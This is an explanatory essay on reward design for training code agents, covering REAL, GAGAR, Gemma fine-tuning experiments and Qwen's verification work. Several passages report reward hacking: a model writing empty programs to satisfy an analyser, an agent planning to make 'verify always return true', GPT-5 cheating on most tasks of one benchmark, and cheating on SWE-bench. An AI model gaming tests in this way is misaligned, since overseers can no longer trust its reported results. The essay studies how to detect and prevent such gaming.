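Reinforcement learning requires a program that scores the model's attempts, but not worked examples of good code. The obvious way to reward quality is to run an analyser on the code and give a point if it finds no problems. When Yao and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the model learned to write empty programs or just comments, which contain nothing for an analyser to flag.

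Their method, REAL, therefore adds a reward for passing tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

The quality score is 1 if the detector finds no defect and 0 otherwise, and a program that fails to run gets −1. A weighted sum still gives some credit to a clean program that does nothing. Stricter designs count quality only if the program passes its tests. For his own experiment, Kadam required a program to pass the tests and have no findings. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes Posterior-GRPO, which counts a second reward only if the code passes its tests.

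The table applies each design to the search page, with α = 0.5 and one extra point for quality in the last column. It assumes that the empty program runs without an error.

| | Quality only | Weighted sum | Both required | Quality counts after tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty program | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Original page, with SQL injection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Page with a placeholder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

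Requiring code to be both correct and clean has a drawback for weak models. If almost no attempt meets both requirements, nearly all of them score zero, and the scores don't distinguish the attempts that are closer to the goal. For code generation, Masud and colleagues recommend using correctness as a filter and, where possible, applying preferences about secondary goals only to correct code.

REAL's combined reward did much better than either part alone. These are the shares of tasks on which the 7-billion-parameter model wrote working code with no detected defect:

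| Reward used in training | Various security flaws | SafeSQL | Type checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 28.7% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 28.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| Both | 61.6% | 85.9% | 62.0% |

However, the same detectors supplied both the reward and the final score, so part of the gain may come from learning what the detectors flag. For maintainability, the detector was the type checker MyPy, which reports missing type annotations among other things, so a model can improve a great deal on that measure without learning to organise a program well.

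The third row also shows that a quality-only reward doesn't always lead to empty code. The 7-billion-parameter model still solved about as many tasks as before, but the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from solving 19.7% of algorithm problems to 4.4%.

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising exception. It studied diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. One of them, DiffuCoder, scored 53.9% on the HumanEval exercises after training with a test reward and 67.1% after training with only Pylint's score. The training tasks were so hard for the model that the test reward stayed near zero, so the model learned very little from it. But training with a reward that only checked whether the output contained extractable code led to 65.2%, so most of the advantage over the test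 reward can't be due to Pylint's measure of quality. On two other benchmarks, training with Pylint's score beat training with the test reward by less than one percentage point.

A gate also works only if the agent can't get around the tests. In a training run that Kadam recounts, an agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". He also reports that GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on a benchmark designed to catch programs that treat the test cases specially. A program that cheats this way passes the gate, and an analyser may find nothing wrong with it.

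### Three ways of fine-tuning Gemma

Kadam's experiment applied three training techniques to two Gemma 4 models. The first trained the model on solutions that passed the tests and had no analyser findings. The second used DPO on pairs of passing solutions, with the solution that had fewer findings marked as preferred. The third used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model only when its solution passed the tests and had no findings.

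The table shows results for the 31-billion-parameter model. Every version generated four solutions per task and kept the one its ranking rule placed first, so the columns differ only in training.

| | No fine-tuning | Clean examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per thousand lines | 19.23 | 16.73 | 15.08 | 12.93 |
| Programs with a security warning | 35.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
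| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.86 | 8.46 | 8.73 | 8.39 |
| Judge's rating, 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 55.4% | 53.7% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 36.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the maintainability issues. For all three techniques, the improvements in the first two rows, which report analyser results, exceed the margin of error, but the changes in the other four rows do not. Human raters scored the reinforcement-learning code 0.07 points higher than code from the untrained models, a difference also well within the margin of error.

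Still, training compares well with the analyser loop, which cut issues further on this model but got a lower rating from the judge. The trained model kept its rating, perhaps because it wrote clean code from the start instead of patching a finished program one warning at a time. On the other Gemma model, with 26 billion parameters, reinforcement learning cut issues from 20.65 to 13.96 and raised the judge's rating by 0.17 points, more than the margin of error.

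The effect on correctness is unclear. Reinforcement learning lowered the 31-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval+ by 5.67 points and raised the other model's by 6.47. Neither model's score changed clearly on problems from programming contests held after the model's training data cutoff.

The main advantage of training is that it should improve a single answer, so there is no need to generate four. Kadam also retrained the 31-billion-parameter model with each of ten published techniques, nine of which use about one call per task. By point estimates, seven of the ten beat a single answer from the original model on every target measure, three beat the better of two answers, and none beat the best of four.

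These training runs were small, lasting from several hours to a few days, and used LoRA, a lightweight method for adjusting models. An AI company can train for much longer on far more tasks, which might change the model more deeply but also gives it more opportunity to learn which problems the analysers miss.

### Ranking the solutions that pass

Xiaomi has used a quality reward on a much larger scale, to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GAGAR.

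The usual training method compares a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If four of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so each pass gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5. A clean solution and a messy one get the same advantage if both pass.

GAGAR sends the whole group to a grader, an agent that can read the repository and run checks. It scores each passing solution on five criteria:

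| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the codebase | 10% |

The scores and any serious problems determine a ranking, and each rank has a factor f between 0 and 1. A passing solution's new advantage is its old advantage times f, divided by the average f of the passing solutions. Suppose the four solutions each have an old advantage of 0.5 and have factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, where 0.2 is the factor for a major defect, such as an unrequested rewrite. The average factor is 0.7375, so the advantages become 0.68, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.14. Apart from rounding, they still add up to 2, but the worst solution gets much less credit.

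When Dong and colleagues applied the factors without restoring the lost credit to keep the total constant, the failures outweighed the successes, the agent's attempts grew much longer, and its test results became unstable.

Rewarding quality with GAGAR also improved test results. The smaller MiMo model resolved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks after 28 training steps with GAGAR, compared with 50.2% with test rewards alone. That gap overstates the benefit, because test-only training had reached 58.5% at step 20 and then got worse. GAGAR's best result was 63.4%, about five points above the test-only result at step 20.

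To measure quality, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade solutions to 30 of the tasks without telling it which method had produced them. The average was 4.03 out of 5 with GAGAR and 3.70 without it. Claude wasn't the grader used in training, which strengthens the result, but it applied the same five criteria. The researchers didn't try to exploit the programs, measure their speed or ask developers to review them.

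The criteria also don't mention security, speed or accessibility by name. The grader would probably mark down `nice_date` as a redundant helper, but the search page's SQL injection would lose credit only if the grader detected it and classified it as a side effect or a bad approach. A better reward reduces the number of omitted attributes but still leaves some out.

### Rewards that wear out

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that no fixed reward will stay useful as models improve, because every check only approximates the user's intent, and stronger models find more ways to pass the check without fulfilling that intent. According to the paper, a reward should be practical to run at training scale, reflect the user's intent and resist cheating, but most existing rewards have only two of these properties. Tests are practical to run and fairly hard to cheat, but they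 cover little of the intent. Language models acting as judges are also practical and cover more of the intent, but they are easier to fool. Expert reviewers are too expensive to use at scale.

For repository tasks, the Qwen Team kept the tests and added a judge that filters out badly specified tasks and a monitor that watches how the agent works. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks resolved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share resolved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these shares add up to the ordinary resolve rate, that rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the agent would have looked worse on the benchmark score alone.

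For web pages, the team uses a judge to score each page's function, appearance, layout and ease of use against a rubric. A judge given only the source code tends to give longer code higher scores, so another version opens the page in a browser and uses it as a visitor would. This version resembles the journeys that Huq and colleagues used to measure accessibility, except that the team uses the results for training.

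*A11yn* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to accessibility. Its reward deducts points for each violation that an accessibility checker finds, and deducts more for severe ones. This works well for color contrast, which agents often get wrong and a program can calculate. It would do little for keyboard use, where checkers miss most problems, and it can't measure whether a label makes sense.

### Reading requirements from the repository

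All these rewards depend on someone deciding in advance what to measure. A competent developer also works out requirements that nobody has listed, often by looking at the existing code.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explains why an agent can learn preferences nobody stated. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine can learn what they want from those surroundings. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it. The method works out which preferences would make the present state likely.

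The club's repository offers similar evidence. Suppose all 12 of its pages that show dates call `format_date`. If the club wanted every page to use this function, each page might have a 95% chance of using it, and the chance that all 12 did would be 0.95¹², or 54%. If nobody cared and developers used it half the time, the chance would be 0.5¹², or 0.02%. By this calculation, an agent that initially gave the rule a 20% chance should now be more than 99% sure of it. That is somewhat overconfident because developers copy from older pages, so the 12 choices aren't independent, but the agent still has good reason to use `format_date`.

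The same reasoning fails if the existing code is bad. If all 12 pages pasted visitors' text into database commands, the agent would conclude that the club wants it that way. Code reflects its developers' habits and mistakes as well as their preferences. An agent should therefore follow the repository on local conventions but general standards on security, even if the surrounding code doesn't meet them.

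A project's history and reviews can help separate preferences from mistakes. For example, one Django query uses `Exists()`, but only the history shows that maintainers tried `distinct()` and had to remove it. Yu and colleagues extracted design constraints from code reviews, turning such episodes into explicit rules.

Training has to teach agents to apply a rule as well as to find it. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested broke many of the constraints even after being shown them, though newer models may comply better.

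Current training methods may discourage agents from searching a repository's history for unstated requirements. The Qwen Team classes searching the history as a behaviour that can lead to cheating, because an agent may find the original fix there. Agents searched the history in 21% of the attempts the team examined. The team removes commits made after the task's original pull request but keeps the older history. A monitor that penalised all use of the history would also stop agents from learning why the code looks the way it does.

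Filtering tasks involves a similar trade-off. The Qwen Team's judge checks whether the tests match the written instruction, since a mismatch can penalise correct solutions. But a test for an unstated requirement also goes beyond the instruction, so if the filter removes every such task, the agent is never rewarded for inferring those requirements. A better filter would keep a task if nearby code or the project's conventions show what is required, which is the rule OpenAI used to decide whether a requirement was fair.

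### When to ask the user

Some requirements don't appear anywhere in the repository. The club's issue is a request for a public page listing members' names, branches and joining dates. Some members may not want strangers to find them there, and if the club has never had a public directory, its code won't show whether they agreed to be listed.

An agent could ask. A question is worthwhile if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the harm of a wrong guess, exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose that an interruption costs two minutes and that the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong in either of these cases:

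- **The date format.** A wrong guess takes 15 minutes to correct, so the expected loss is 1.5 minutes and the agent should just choose.
- **Publishing the names.** A wrong guess costs the club ten hours of complaints and apologies, so the expected loss is an hour and the agent should ask.

An agent has little chance to learn to ask about unstated requirements from tasks like those in SWE-bench, which give it an issue and a repository but nobody to ask. When the reward is based on tests, asking a question only wastes a step. Training an agent to ask good questions would need a person, or a model playing one, who knows the unstated requirements and reveals them only when asked. The reward would also have to penalize each question, or the agent would ask about everything.

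Asking questions also has limits because, as the Qwen Team points out, people often can't describe everything they expect until they see a result that gets something wrong. For the search page, showing the secretary a draft with real names might work better than asking about privacy in general.

The team also trains on user feedback, which it considers the most faithful signal. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 percentage points on one. Users can say whether a page is slow or confusing, but they are unlikely to report an SQL injection flaw or a duplicate function, which they never see.

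### What to keep out of training

In REAL and GAGAR, adding a quality reward improved quality scores without sacrificing correctness. Rewards also may not need to be perfect if companies keep replacing them, as the Qwen Team recommends. But for Kadam's Gemma models, the analysers showed large gains while independent measures showed almost none. Many other studies couldn't have detected such a gap, since only 15 of the 124 studies of training techniques in Kadam's review measured any quality attribute other than the one they were trying to improve.

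The sceptics have better evidence on general quality, though it comes from small training runs. The optimists are right that training can teach specific habits, such as using placeholders, and some of those habits matter a great deal. But none of these experiments trained an agent on one kind of unstated requirement and then tested it on another. Without that test, we can't tell whether an agent has learned to look for what a project needs or has only memorised more rules.

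Developers could run a simple test by withholding some of an analyser's rules from the reward. Suppose the analyser has 80 rules and the reward uses 60 of them, chosen at random. If training halves the warnings from those 60 and cuts warnings from the other 20 by nearly as much, the model has probably learned something general. If warnings from the other 20 hardly change, it has learned only the rules in the reward.

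Other measures would reveal particular kinds of gaming:

- **Attacks on the running program**, if the reward came from a static analyser. A model that has only learned to avoid warnings will still write code that attackers can exploit.
- **Program length and total issues**, if the reward uses a rate per line. A program with 10 issues in 500 lines can halve its rate by adding 500 harmless lines.
- **New tests written after training**, to catch programs that treat the known tests specially.
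- **Blind review by developers**, if a language model supplied the reward, since another model may share its tastes.
- **A follow-up task for a different agent**, to check whether code that scores well is also easier to extend.

Each of these measures stops being independent once a company uses it as a reward, so the company then needs a new one to check the results. Good measures of maintainability are scarce, so it may be wiser to keep the best one out of training.
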